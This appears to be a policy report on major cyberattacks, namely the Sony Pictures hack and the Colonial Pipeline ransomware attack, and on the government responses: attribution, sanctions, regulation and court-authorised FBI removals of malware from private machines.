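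General statistics on cyberattacks are too poor to provide these numbers. In 2011 Rosenzweig cited an estimate that cyber intrusions cost Britain £27 billion a year, and a critic who called the study "nonsense". He thought the total economic damage was probably significant but not insurmountable, and that nobody could make a fair estimate for a single grave attack on national security. Fifteen years later Dykstra and Yurcik wrote that the field still didn't know how many breaches had happened the previous year, partly because organisations define a breach differently and many breaches go unnoticed. They also found little rigorous evidence on which defences reduce risk across large numbers of organisations.

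The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing AI model weights as of December 2025. Theft is still possible, since many of the most ambitious state intrusions stay secret. A government deciding whether advanced security at an AI developer is worth $1 billion a year therefore has to rely on expert judgement for the probability of theft and guess what the thief would do with the model.

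## The Sony Pictures attack of 2014

In theory, public attribution and deterrence are jobs for a government, and the US government took them on for Sony Pictures Entertainment even though the country could easily manage without the company. In November 2014, hackers erased about half the computers of Sony Pictures, the Hollywood studio of the Japanese electronics company Sony, and then tried to stop it from releasing a comedy about North Korea. The US government blamed North Korea and responded with sanctions and, years later, criminal charges.

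### The film and the studio's defences

*The Interview* is about a talk-show host and a producer who set out to kill Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader. In June 2014, days after the first trailer appeared, the North Korean government called the film an act of terrorism and war and threatened "a merciless counter-measure". *Sony Pictures* (Elkind, 2015), an investigation for Fortune magazine, reported that the studio reacted by taking Sony's name off the film, spending $550,000 on digitally altering pictures of the Kim family, and arguing with the filmmakers for three months about how gory Kim's death should be, but did not strengthen its network.

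People involved disagree about whether anyone had warned the studio about hacking. Bruce Bennett, a North Korea specialist at RAND, told Elkind that he had raised the possibility with the studio's chief executive, Michael Lynton. He said he had also described a 2013 attack, widely blamed on North Korea, that did $700 million of damage to South Korean banks and broadcasters. Sony denied receiving any such warning. Lynton had also consulted a senior State Department official, who didn't mention hacking, according to Lynton's note of the conversation.

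The studio was an easy target. Its email had no two-step login, and up to seven years of messages sat unencrypted on its servers. Staff kept administrators' passwords in files with names like "Computer Passwords". In September 2014 auditors found that nobody had monitored one firewall and 148 other network devices for months. The weak security was partly a deliberate choice. The studio's security chief, Jason Spaltro, had told a trade magazine in 2007 that he would "not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss".

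### The intrusion, the wiped machines and the leaks

The hackers were inside the network by September 2014, according to the FBI. *The Hacking of Sony Pictures*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), explains that they probably got in by emailing employees links to a fake Apple login page, then trying the passwords they collected there on the same people's Sony accounts. They eventually obtained the login of a senior IT employee, which gave them access to the whole network because Sony stored sensitive and ordinary data together. They then copied terabytes of files, slowly enough for the traffic to pass as the studio's normal transfers of film and video.

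On 21 November, several executives received an email demanding money, which the studio forwarded to the FBI. Three days later, employees who logged on heard the sound of gunfire and saw a red skeleton above a threat to publish the company's secrets. Within an hour the hackers' software had erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers. It overwrote the data in seven ways and disabled the machines' start-up software. The studio went back to fax machines and paid its 7,000 employees with paper cheques. Rebuilding the network took more than two months, and a more secure replacement was due to take about a year.

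Over the next three weeks the hackers, who called themselves the Guardians of Peace, published nine batches of stolen files. The files included salaries, medical records, executives' embarrassing emails and the Social Security numbers of more than 47,000 people. Five films also appeared on piracy sites, four of them before their release.

### The threat to cinemas

The hackers first mentioned *The Interview* on 8 December, two weeks after wiping Sony's computers. On 16 December they threatened to attack cinemas that showed it and told people to remember 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no credible intelligence of a plot, but all five big American cinema chains refused to show the film. On 17 December Sony cancelled the Christmas release and said it had no other plans for the film.

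Lynton said the chains had left him no choice. But at least 150 independent cinemas had wanted to show the film, and Elkind found that commercial motives had also shaped the decision. The big chains insist on a period when nobody can watch a new film at home, so releasing this one online would have ended any chance that they would change their minds and show it.

The hackers prevented a wide cinema release, but after a public outcry Sony found other outlets for the film. Google and Microsoft strengthened their own defences and offered it online from 24 December, and more than 300 independent cinemas showed it from Christmas Day. By June 2015 the film had taken more than $40 million online and $12 million in cinemas, though the studio lost money on it.

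### The FBI names North Korea

Sony called the FBI within hours of the attack, and agents arrived at the studio the same afternoon. On 9 December a senior FBI official said the bureau had not attributed the attack to North Korea. On 19 December, 25 days after the machines went dark, it did. In its statement, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* reproduces, the FBI gave three technical grounds:

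- The software that erased the data resembled earlier North Korean software, down to specific lines of code.
- It contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure.
- The tools resembled those from the 2013 attack on South Korea.

The FBI held back the rest of its evidence to protect its sources.

Many security experts were not convinced by the FBI's conclusion that North Korea was responsible. Hackers can plant false clues, and these hackers had asked for money before they mentioned a film. Norse, a security firm that had tried to sell its services to Sony three weeks before the attack, blamed laid-off employees but later accepted that North Korea was responsible, with some inside help. Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike told PBS News Hour that his company agreed with the FBI and had followed the same North Korean group since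 2006.

In *Learning from the Attack against Sony*, Lin (2015) thought the sceptics misunderstood intelligence work. Analysts often combine many weak pieces of evidence that point the same way, and they may have evidence they can't publish, such as an intercepted phone call. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that secret evidence of this kind had been critical. Outsiders therefore had to take the strongest evidence on trust. The government published much more evidence in 2018, when it brought criminal charges.

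### Obama's promise and his complaint

At a press conference on the day of the FBI's statement (The White House, *Remarks by the President in Year-End Press Conference*, 2014), Barack Obama promised that the United States would "respond proportionally", at a place and time of its choosing. He also said that Sony had made a mistake in withdrawing the film and that he wished the company had spoken to him first.

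After Obama criticised Sony's decision about the film, Lynton replied that he had spoken to senior people at the White House and asked for help. According to Insurance Journal, both sides agreed that they had talked, but not about whether to release the film. Sony had wanted to know how seriously to take the threats against cinemas. Officials said little because much of the information was secret and they didn't want to set a precedent of advising individual companies or seem to favour any of them. They told Sony that the decision about the film was its own.

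### The internet outage, the sanctions and the charges

North Korea intermittently lost its internet connection between about 20 and 23 December, and its government blamed the United States. *Talking Loud and Carrying a Small Stick*, a commentary on the North Korea website 38 North, and Levi's *Is the Sony Hack the Dawn of Cyber Deterrence?* both report that American officials denied involvement. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014* reports that a State Department spokeswoman had added to the speculation by saying that people would see some American responses and might not see others. A month later, Lin wrote that nobody knew who was responsible for the outages.

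The response the government acknowledged came on 2 January 2015, when Obama signed an order allowing new sanctions. The Treasury used it the same day to block the property of ten North Korean officials and three organisations, including the country's military intelligence agency. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Executive Order* (2015) links the order directly to the Sony attack and calls it the "first aspect" of the administration's response.

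Officials said that none of the people on the sanctions list was directly implicated in the attack, according to Reuters' *U.S. slaps more sanctions on North Korea after Sony hack* (2015). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 13687* (2015), lets the Treasury sanction any official or agency of the North Korean government. It also cites the country's breaches of United Nations resolutions and its human rights abuses.

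On 6 September 2018, nearly four years after the attack, prosecutors made public a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* summarises the evidence that linked the Sony attack to later ones, including shared email accounts, aliases, code and North Korean internet addresses. The two charges carry maximum sentences of five and twenty years. But Park was probably in North Korea, as PBS News Hour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) noted, so prosecutors had little prospect of testing their evidence at trial. The Treasury also sanctioned Park and his employer, which prosecutors described as a front for the North Korean government.

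### Who did which job

| Function | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the firm's own network | Sony | Left basic gaps before the attack and rebuilt the network afterwards |
| Warning and intelligence | Perhaps private advisers; no known government warning before the attack | Bennett says he warned Lynton, which Sony denies |
| Attribution | The FBI, with the intelligence agencies | Named North Korea after 25 days |
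| Disruption | Nobody who has admitted it | The cause of the outage is unknown |
| Punishment and deterrence | The federal government | Sanctions in 2015, charges and more sanctions in 2018 |
| Bearing the loss | Sony, its insurers and its employees | Paid for repairs and lived with the leaks |

The government was weakest at warning companies. Alperovitch said that intelligence about the North Korean group had existed for most of eight years, and that companies could have prevented this kind of attack if they had received it and searched their networks for signs of the group. He wanted the government to declassify more of it. However, he worked for a company that sells security, and Sony Pictures, which had left its own firewall unmonitored, might not have used the information.

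Sony came closest to disruption when it reportedly planted large numbers of fake copies of its stolen files on the file-sharing networks where people were downloading them. The fakes made the real files harder for downloaders to find but did not affect the hackers.

Sony's own costs were modest for a company with almost $70 billion in yearly revenue. In February 2015, Sony estimated them at about $15 million and expected its insurers to cover a significant portion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony trims full-year loss forecast to $1.4 billion* (2015). By the end of March the figure had reached $41 million, with lawsuits still to come.

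Spaltro's $1 million estimate of the loss was therefore much too low, but his reasoning was partly right. Spending $10 million to avoid a $41 million loss is worthwhile for the company only if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least about 24 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm to the people whose records the hackers published. Employees sued Sony over some of that harm, and by June 2015 seven of their cases had become one proposed class action.

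### Was it vandalism?

In a CNN interview shortly after his press conference, Obama called the attack "cyber-vandalism" and said it was not an act of war. Senator John McCain replied that it was a new form of warfare. *The Sony Hack Is Not 'Cybervandalism'* (Foreign Policy, 2014) argued that Obama's word made the attack a crime for lawyers and courts when he needed to frighten future attackers. The essay also raised the question of what the government would have considered doing if North Korea had used explosives.

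Lin proposed judging a cyberattack by its effects, so that one that did as much damage as a missile strike would be treated like one. By that test, the attack on Sony was not an act of war, because nobody had died and, he thought, the studio could restore its data from backups. He may have been too optimistic about the backups, since Steinberg and colleagues wrote that recovering the data would be impossible or too expensive. Backups also could not make leaked medical records private again. Even so, the attack did far less damage than a missile strike would.

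"Vandalism" is still a poor description, because the attackers made demands, which vandals don't usually do. The FBI said the combination of destruction and coercion set this attack apart from the many others it had seen. A foreign government had used the damage, and the threat of more, to try to control which films Americans could watch.

### Should the government protect a film studio?

Tim Sample, a former staff director of the House intelligence committee, thought Sony was "going out of its way to play the victim". He told FedScoop (*Response to Sony hack reveals limits of U.S. cyber doctrine*) that the country had decided to leave companies to protect themselves. He saw no specific damage to national security, so he wasn't sure the government had any responsibility to respond. According to 38 North, it was odd to impose sanctions over an attack on a film studio after attacks on companies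 of much greater strategic importance, including a defence contractor from which spies may have taken blueprints of the F-35 fighter.

Sony's poor security made its claim to public help look weaker. But the FBI official Joseph Demarest said the attack would have got past 90% of private companies' defences. Lin thought the attack was not particularly sophisticated, so Demarest's figure may reflect the weakness of ordinary corporate security more than North Korea's skill. Shulkitas (2018), in *The Sony Pictures Hack*, a paper from the US Naval War College, argued for minimum security standards, or legal liability for companies if nobody could agree on standards. The model was American credit cards, where a 1970s limit on customers' losses from fraud pushed card companies to improve security. A government can impose standards or liability and still punish the attacker.

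The best argument for acting was the potential harm to audiences and other studios. Obama worried that if threats could stop a satire, other producers would begin to censor themselves, and that documentaries and news reports would be next. This argument didn't depend on Sony's importance or conduct, and it also explains why the administration might respond to an attack on a studio even after larger thefts from more strategic companies.

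Supporters of the response said it had settled whether the US government would act on behalf of a private company after an attack. Insurance Journal took Obama's promise to retaliate to mean that it would. There was some precedent, since in May 2014 prosecutors had charged five Chinese military hackers with breaking into American businesses. But Obama was the first president to publicly promise retaliation, and then impose sanctions, over an attack on a company outside critical infrastructure.

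The precedent is limited because officials acted only after the damage and didn't commit to doing the same for the next company. The 2016 directive on cyber incidents didn't create such a commitment either. Under a standard clause, the sanctions order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government.

### Too slow and too weak to deter?

FedScoop complained that the administration had taken nearly six weeks to respond. Most of that time went on attribution, but 38 North thought the FBI had moved with unprecedented speed, and some security researchers thought it had moved too fast to be sure who was responsible. Retaliating sooner would have meant acting on weaker evidence against a country that denied involvement.

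The complaint that the response was weak is better supported. North Korea had been under sanctions for decades, and the officials on the new list had few financial ties abroad, so 38 North judged the measures largely symbolic. The Foreign Policy essay had predicted this before the sanctions were announced, and urged the White House to consider a cyberattack on a target such as Yongbyon, the centre of North Korea's nuclear programme. Officials who opposed destroying North Korean data said that doing so would legitimise what the hackers had done to Sony and could start an exchange of cyberattacks in which American banks and power companies had more to lose.

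Financial pressure had worked on North Korea at least once. Jack Pritchard, a former US envoy, recalled that in 2005 the Treasury acted against a small bank in Macao that held only about $25 million of North Korean money. By his account, this greatly alarmed North Korea, which first behaved worse and then returned to negotiations. Levi, who runs a security consultancy, hoped that the Sony response would have a similar effect on hackers, because states had until then attacked companies without facing consequences.

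The law firm Venable's *New Sanctions Imposed on North Korea Following Cyber Attack* reported that officials had said the sanctions should deter North Korea, China and others. North Korea kept hacking. According to the 2018 complaint, the same group stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 and sent malicious emails to American defence contractors in 2016 and 2017. It also created WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

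The sanctions could still have discouraged something narrower, such as another attempt to silence an American company. If North Korea made no such attempt, it may have feared punishment, or it may have found no other film that offended it as much. Nobody can tell which from a single case, because nobody can observe what North Korea would have done if it had gone unpunished. For the same reason, nobody can tell from this case whether the strike that Foreign Policy's essayist wanted would have deterred further attacks or provoked them.

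## The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021

In May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide, believed to be based in Russia, locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. No evidence has emerged that the Russian government directed the gang, so the case is limited evidence about attacks by states.

Writers on state attacks still cite the case, partly because American police could not reach the gang. Senator Rob Portman said a month later that such gangs often have "at least the tacit acceptance" of the governments of the countries they work from. A company can do as little about a gang sheltered in this way as about a foreign intelligence service. The attack also did much wider harm to outsiders than the Sony hack, which mainly hurt the studio and its employees. Petrol stations along the East Coast ran out of fuel.

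### An old account and a five-day shutdown

Colonial's 5,500 miles of pipeline carry more than 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day, about 45% of what the East Coast uses. Much of the public detail about the attack comes from Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, who answered questions from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 June 2021. The transcript is in the committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

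The intruders got in through an old remote-access account that Colonial no longer meant to use. Colonial required a second login step for its normal remote access, but this account needed only a password. Blount said that the password was complicated and that investigators didn't yet know how the gang had got it. Colonial had overlooked the account, and so had the testers hired to look for ways into the network.

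The gang copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then encrypted Colonial's office systems, so the company couldn't use them without a key. According to the Department of Justice, DarkSide's developers leased their software to other criminals for a fee or a share of the proceeds.

Early on Friday 7 May, a control-room supervisor shut down the pipeline. Investigators later found no sign that the hackers had reached the equipment that controls the flow of fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021) explains that the operators feared the attack might spread there from the office systems by some route they didn't know about, so they disconnected the two sets of systems. They also couldn't rule out a physical attack, so staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the pipeline looking for damage.

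The whole pipeline had been down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000. This time it stayed down until Wednesday afternoon. Drivers panic-bought fuel, many stations ran dry and prices rose. Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues, though he said his main concern on the first day had been ambulances and other emergency services. The federal government declared a state of emergency in 17 states, according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

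### The ransom

Blount decided on the first evening to negotiate, and on 8 May Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. The FBI and CISA strongly advise victims not to pay, because ransoms encourage more attacks. Blount knew this but understood that the decision was "solely ours as a private company", and the White House also left it to Colonial. Paying a group under American sanctions can break the law, so the company's lawyers and negotiators repeatedly checked that DarkSide was not on the sanctions list.

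A longer shutdown would have hurt everyone who needed fuel, while paying gave the gang money and a reason to attack someone else. Blount said he had put the country's interests first. It is unclear whether the payment got the fuel moving sooner. Blount said the gang's key worked "to some degree", but Colonial also had good backups, although it took days to check them. A month later, Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems.

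On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the bitcoins. That was 85% of the coins, but the price of bitcoin had fallen, so they were worth about $2.3 million, just over half of what Colonial had paid. Investigators had traced the payment through bitcoin's public transaction record to an address for which the FBI had the private key, which works roughly like a password. The department did not explain how the FBI had got the key.

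This was the first ransom seizure by the Justice Department's new ransomware task force, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Portman warned that the government would not be able to recover the ransom for every victim. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, a former Obama adviser, thanked Colonial for calling the FBI quickly.

### How the company and the government divided the work

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours. The agents already suspected DarkSide and brought in colleagues in California who specialised in the gang. Attribution was therefore much quicker than in the Sony case, where it took 25 days. It was also less disputed, because DarkSide claimed responsibility.

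The company did not call CISA, which helps victims recover. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators he didn't think Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI had not done so. This remark disappointed Blount. He explained that the FBI had said in the first conversation that it would include CISA in a call later that day, and that CISA was on that call just after noon. Colonial's omission therefore caused little delay, but it made the flow of information to other pipeline companies depend on the FBI. CISA then published some of the internet addresses the attackers had used so that other operators could look for them.

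Colonial hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and restore its systems, and later added two more firms, Dragos and Black Hills. It did not ask the government for technical help with its network. With Colonial's permission, Mandiant shared its findings with CISA.

The government concentrated on the fuel supply and relaxed transport rules so that truck drivers could work longer hours and carry more fuel. The Energy Department led the response, as the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021) describes, and Blount found it a great help to brief all the agencies through one department. After the SolarWinds compromise, a Russian espionage operation that affected many organisations, the government had set up a special group of agencies to coordinate its response. It did not set one up for Colonial because only a single company was involved.

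The government also had to deal with Russia. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that companies could protect their own facilities but could not put pressure on governments that harbour criminals. President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin on the subject when they met in Geneva that June. DarkSide had already announced its "retirement", citing its financial success and pressure from American law enforcement, though the gang's own account is weak evidence that the pressure worked.

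### From guidance to orders

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airport passengers, is also responsible for the security of American pipelines. It had been able to issue binding rules since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines. TSA and the industry maintained that rules were unnecessary because companies already had security programmes. TSA had also told Congress that cyber threats were emerging "much faster than the Government's ability to write regulations". In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found that TSA's pipeline programme had too few staff and outdated risk assessments.

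TSA changed its approach within three weeks of the attack. Its first order, *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), took effect on 28 May 2021 and applied to operators that TSA had notified of their critical status. These operators had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their security with TSA's recommendations. TSA later extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

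According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), a second order took effect on 26 July 2021 and went further by requiring operators to adopt specified protective measures, write a plan for responding to attacks, and have an outside party review their systems' design every year. TSA issued both orders under emergency powers, which let it skip the usual public consultation.

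Oil and gas groups complained that the rules ignored differences in how pipelines work and use technology, as ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators* reported. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second order to set the results that operators must achieve and let them choose the methods. Each operator now writes its own plan, and TSA approves it and inspects the company to check that it follows the plan. Operators told TSA that they often had to revise and resubmit their first plans several times because they weren't sure how much detail the agency wanted.

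The orders were temporary, so TSA has had to keep renewing them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists ten versions up to July 2024, and the security firm Dragos (2025) describes another from 2025. The second series was still mandatory in January 2026, when TSA (2026) reported that all the operators it covered had approved plans. The country has more than 2,200 pipeline operators, but TSA concentrates on the top 100, which carry 85% of the oil and gas. TSA's estimates of the time each company spends on the required plans, reports and records add up to about 800 staff hours a year, not counting work on the protective measures themselves.

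In November 2024, the TSA proposed a permanent rule that would also cover railways and some bus companies (TSA, 2024). It had not finalized the rule by June 2026.

### The 2022 reporting law

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The Colonial case had shown why reporting matters, since CISA can't warn other companies about an attack it hasn't heard of. The law will require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena a company that ignores its questions, and a company that defies the subpoena may face legal action or lose the right to federal contracts. CIRCIA doesn't forbid ransom payments or require any particular level of security.

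The duty to report won't apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than five years after the attack, most critical infrastructure companies can therefore still choose whether to tell CISA about an intrusion, except for the pipeline operators under TSA's orders.

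| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA's pipeline orders | About 100 pipeline operators | Incident reports, security plans, assessments | In force since 2021 through repeated renewals |
| TSA's permanent rule | About 293 operators, 115 of them pipelines | Similar duties on a permanent footing | Proposed in November 2024, not final in June 2026 |
| CIRCIA | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors | Reports of serious incidents and ransom payments | Law since 2022, final rule at the White House in November 2026 |

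The numbers of organisations and the expected costs come from the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* (2026). TSA's permanent rule would cost $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year for each operator. CIRCIA would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, an average of only about $400 a year for each organisation, because most will seldom have anything to report.

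Industry has complained more about having to report the same incident several times than about reporting itself. A pipeline company with a terminal at a port might have to report to the Coast Guard "without delay", to CISA within 24 hours under TSA's rule, and to CISA again within 72 hours under CIRCIA. Each rule defines an incident differently. CIRCIA allows an exemption for companies that already send a similar report to another agency, if that agency has an agreement with CISA. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how many facilities would face all three sets of rules. It also noted that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulation could delay or narrow the two unfinished sets.

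### Why Colonial led to new duties and Sony did not

The government responded to the Sony attack mainly by punishing North Korea, and it imposed no new security rules on film studios. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, it recovered money and pressured Russia, but the main lasting result was more duties for companies.

The difference in external harm explains much of this. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Blount whether Colonial had considered what an attack would do to consumers and the American economy when it decided how much to spend on security. "I would not say that we approached it that way," he replied. He added that the company had always known how important the pipeline was to the public and that its board had never refused money for safety or security. Even so, his answer closely fits the economic argument about external harm.

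The law also made pipelines easier to regulate than film studios, because TSA could already give orders to pipeline companies and needed only a reason to do so.

### Can rules help against a state?

In 2019, two years before the DarkSide attack, the president of the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, a trade group, said that pipeline operators had become concerned about "sophisticated, well-resourced nation state actors" whose software could stay hidden in a system for a long time. If foreign states are the real danger, the industry can object that no security rule will make a pipeline company able to defend itself against one.

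American intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that China was almost certainly capable of cyberattacks that would disrupt oil and gas pipelines. Chinese hackers had already broken into the networks of American gas pipeline companies between 2011 and 2013. A state might also want to damage the equipment, which DarkSide apparently never tried to do. In a 2007 experiment, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory took over the controls of a power generator and ran it until it failed, while the monitoring system showed normal operation.

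The attack that stopped a large share of the East Coast's fuel did not require the abilities of a state. The missing second login step is a basic precaution that RAND's scale for AI companies requires even at its lowest level. States also exploit such weaknesses, so fixing them at least makes their attacks harder.

A rule might not have prevented this attack, however. Colonial was willing to pay for a second login step and had one for its other remote access, but it overlooked an old account, as did the testers it hired. An outside reviewer under TSA's rules might have missed the account too.

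Rules may do more good by limiting the damage once an attacker is inside. Colonial stopped pumping because its staff didn't know whether an intruder could cross from the office systems to the pipeline controls. A company that has separated these systems properly and practised working without its office computers has a better chance of keeping the fuel moving, whoever the attacker is. TSA's orders are partly about these measures. Geller (2026) reported in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* that the government had also shifted its strategy in recent years from preventing attacks towards recovering from them. These measures would help less against a state that had already reached the controls.

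Senator Ron Johnson doubted that the government could keep its standards up to date, and he didn't want it to punish companies for being victims of crime. He preferred private certification, with an audit every six months and lower insurance premiums for companies that did well. But premiums mostly reflect losses that an insurer would have to cover, and few of the people queuing for petrol had a claim on Colonial's insurer. The lower premiums would therefore not reflect much of the harm that made the attack a national problem. TSA's 2022 change from prescribing methods to requiring results partly addresses Johnson's concern about outdated standards.

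Blount was more open to regulation than Johnson. He told the committee that it could be "healthy" and that standards would especially help smaller companies, but that private industry couldn't solve the problem alone. His position is more convincing than the claim that rules are pointless against states. No security plan will give a pipeline company secret intelligence about Chinese hackers or influence over the Russian government, so the government should supply those, but the company should still close its old accounts.

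There is still little evidence that the rules have made pipelines safer. TSA can show that every operator it covers has an approved plan, whereas in 2021 it didn't track whether companies followed its voluntary guidelines. But it has not published figures showing that intrusions have become rarer or shutdowns shorter.

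## Cases in which governments acted on private networks

Colonial never asked the government for technical help, and officials stayed out of its network. In a few other cases, a government agency has worked on privately owned machines, either at the owner's request or because a court allowed it to act without asking the owner. Australia has passed a law that lets its signals agency intervene even if a company refuses.

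### Google asks the NSA for help

In December 2009 hackers from China broke into Google. They went after its source code and got into Gmail accounts, according to Newser's *Google Teams With NSA to Fight Cyberattacks* (2010). Google was then in much the same position as an AI developer is now, because its most valuable property was a set of files that a thief only needed to copy.

Google went to the NSA soon afterwards. *Google to Partner with NSA for Cyber-Security* (Prince, 2010) reported that the agency was to help analyse the attack so that the company could improve its defences. The NSA needed no warrant because Google had invited it, but they did need an agreement. According to *Google turns to NSA for help in cyberattack defences* (The Register, 2010), this took some time to settle because Google wanted to share data without breaking its own terms of service or American data protection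 law.

Google had agreed to the NSA's help without its users' consent. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned that a secret agreement could affect the privacy of millions of people, according to ABA Journal's *Google Seeks Help from Spy Agency on Hack Attacks, Raising Privacy Concerns*. His group asked for the NSA's records of its dealings with Google, but in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency didn't have to confirm or deny that it had any. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the help achieved. The same intruders had reportedly broken into about 30 other companies.

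In another, more successful case from 2010, American intelligence agencies learned that China had found a flaw in the BIOS, the basic software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. According to Reiber's *A Public, Private War*, the agencies worked through a confidential forum with technology companies, which could change the machines, to get a fix onto hundreds of thousands of computers.

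This kind of help depends on trust, which fell in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed how the NSA collected data through American technology companies. Several of those companies then ended parts of their security cooperation with the government. One senior technologist told Reiber that he would once have left his job to work on cybersecurity for the government without pay, but after the leaks he told his company to stop working with it. Employees can also object, and in 2018 protests by Google staff led the company to give up an AI contract with the Defense Department.

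### Deleting back doors from Exchange servers

In April 2021 the FBI accessed hundreds of private email servers without asking their owners. Hackers had used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program organisations use to run their own email, to plant web shells, small scripts that let an intruder control a server remotely. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group called Hafnium, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*, but the government did not name a country in its announcement.

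Microsoft published a fix on 2 March 2021, and owners removed the hackers' web shells (scripts that gave remote access) from thousands of machines, but hundreds were still infected at the end of the month. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), the FBI copied each remaining web shell left by one of the hacking groups, then used the shell to send the server a command to delete it. Afterwards the FBI tried to notify the owners by email, or through their internet providers if it had no address for them.

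A federal court in Texas authorised the operation. A 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure had made such warrants practical by letting one judge approve a remote search of hacked computers in many judicial districts, where investigators would otherwise have needed a warrant in each.

The FBI's command did not install Microsoft's fix or look for anything else the hackers had left behind. If an owner still did nothing, hackers could break into the server again through the same flaw. To ask permission first, the FBI would have had to find hundreds of owners who had not acted on six weeks of public warnings, but those owners could then have objected to the FBI running commands on their email systems.

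### Volt Typhoon's routers and the PlugX removals

In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's approval, deleted malware from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices and blocked their contact with the hackers who controlled them. The hackers, a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon, had been sending attacks through the routers so that the traffic seemed to come from inside the United States. Their targets included communications, energy, transport and water companies, so the operation protected people other than the routers' owners. The FBI announced the operation at the end of January 2024.

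Most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* acknowledges that restarting a router also removed the FBI's protection. Officials therefore urged owners to buy new routers, but owners had little selfish reason to do so, since the old ones still worked and the harm fell on others.

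The operation disrupted the router botnet that hid the hackers but didn't remove them from their targets' networks. They had already broken into thousands of organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *US Gov Disrupts SOHO Router Botnet Used by Chinese APT Volt Typhoon*, and those organisations had to find and remove them.

PlugX was malware that stole from the machines it infected, and most owners did not know it was there. The Chinese government had paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop a version of it. Sekoia, a French security company, found a way to command the malware to delete itself, and led an international clean-up with French police. The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine warrants, the first obtained in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI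 Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

Owners learned of the deletion afterwards through their internet providers, so some may have gone months without knowing about it. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reported that the FBI gave no warning because the hackers might have changed their methods. That concern was realistic, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* records that another Chinese group had tried and failed to stop the FBI from dismantling its network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices.

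### The operations of 2026

In Operation Masquerade, announced in April 2026, the FBI sent commands to routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 U.S. states. The hackers had changed the settings that tell a router where to look up internet addresses, which let them send selected victims to fake versions of services such as Microsoft's webmail and collect their passwords. The FBI's commands gathered evidence, restored the settings and blocked the route the hackers had used to get in. Owners could undo the FBI's changes with a factory reset, and officials again asked them to replace old routers and update the rest. Microsoft and the telecommunications company Lumen provided technical help, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*.

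The FBI had already taken a network of hundreds of routers away from Russian military intelligence in January 2024. The hijacking it stopped in 2026 had been going on since at least 2024, so losing the first network did not persuade the Russians to give up the method.

In August 2026 the U.S. government, with court approval, seized the internet domains needed by two platforms that a Chinese group called QTFY ran. One platform found and infected poorly protected devices, and the other routed attacks through them. The group's customers included China's army and Ministry of State Security, according to FOX 13 News' *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the group's victims. The FBI did not enter anyone's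 machines in this operation. Seizing a domain raises fewer problems of consent than sending commands to a privately owned router, but it doesn't by itself delete anything from an infected device.

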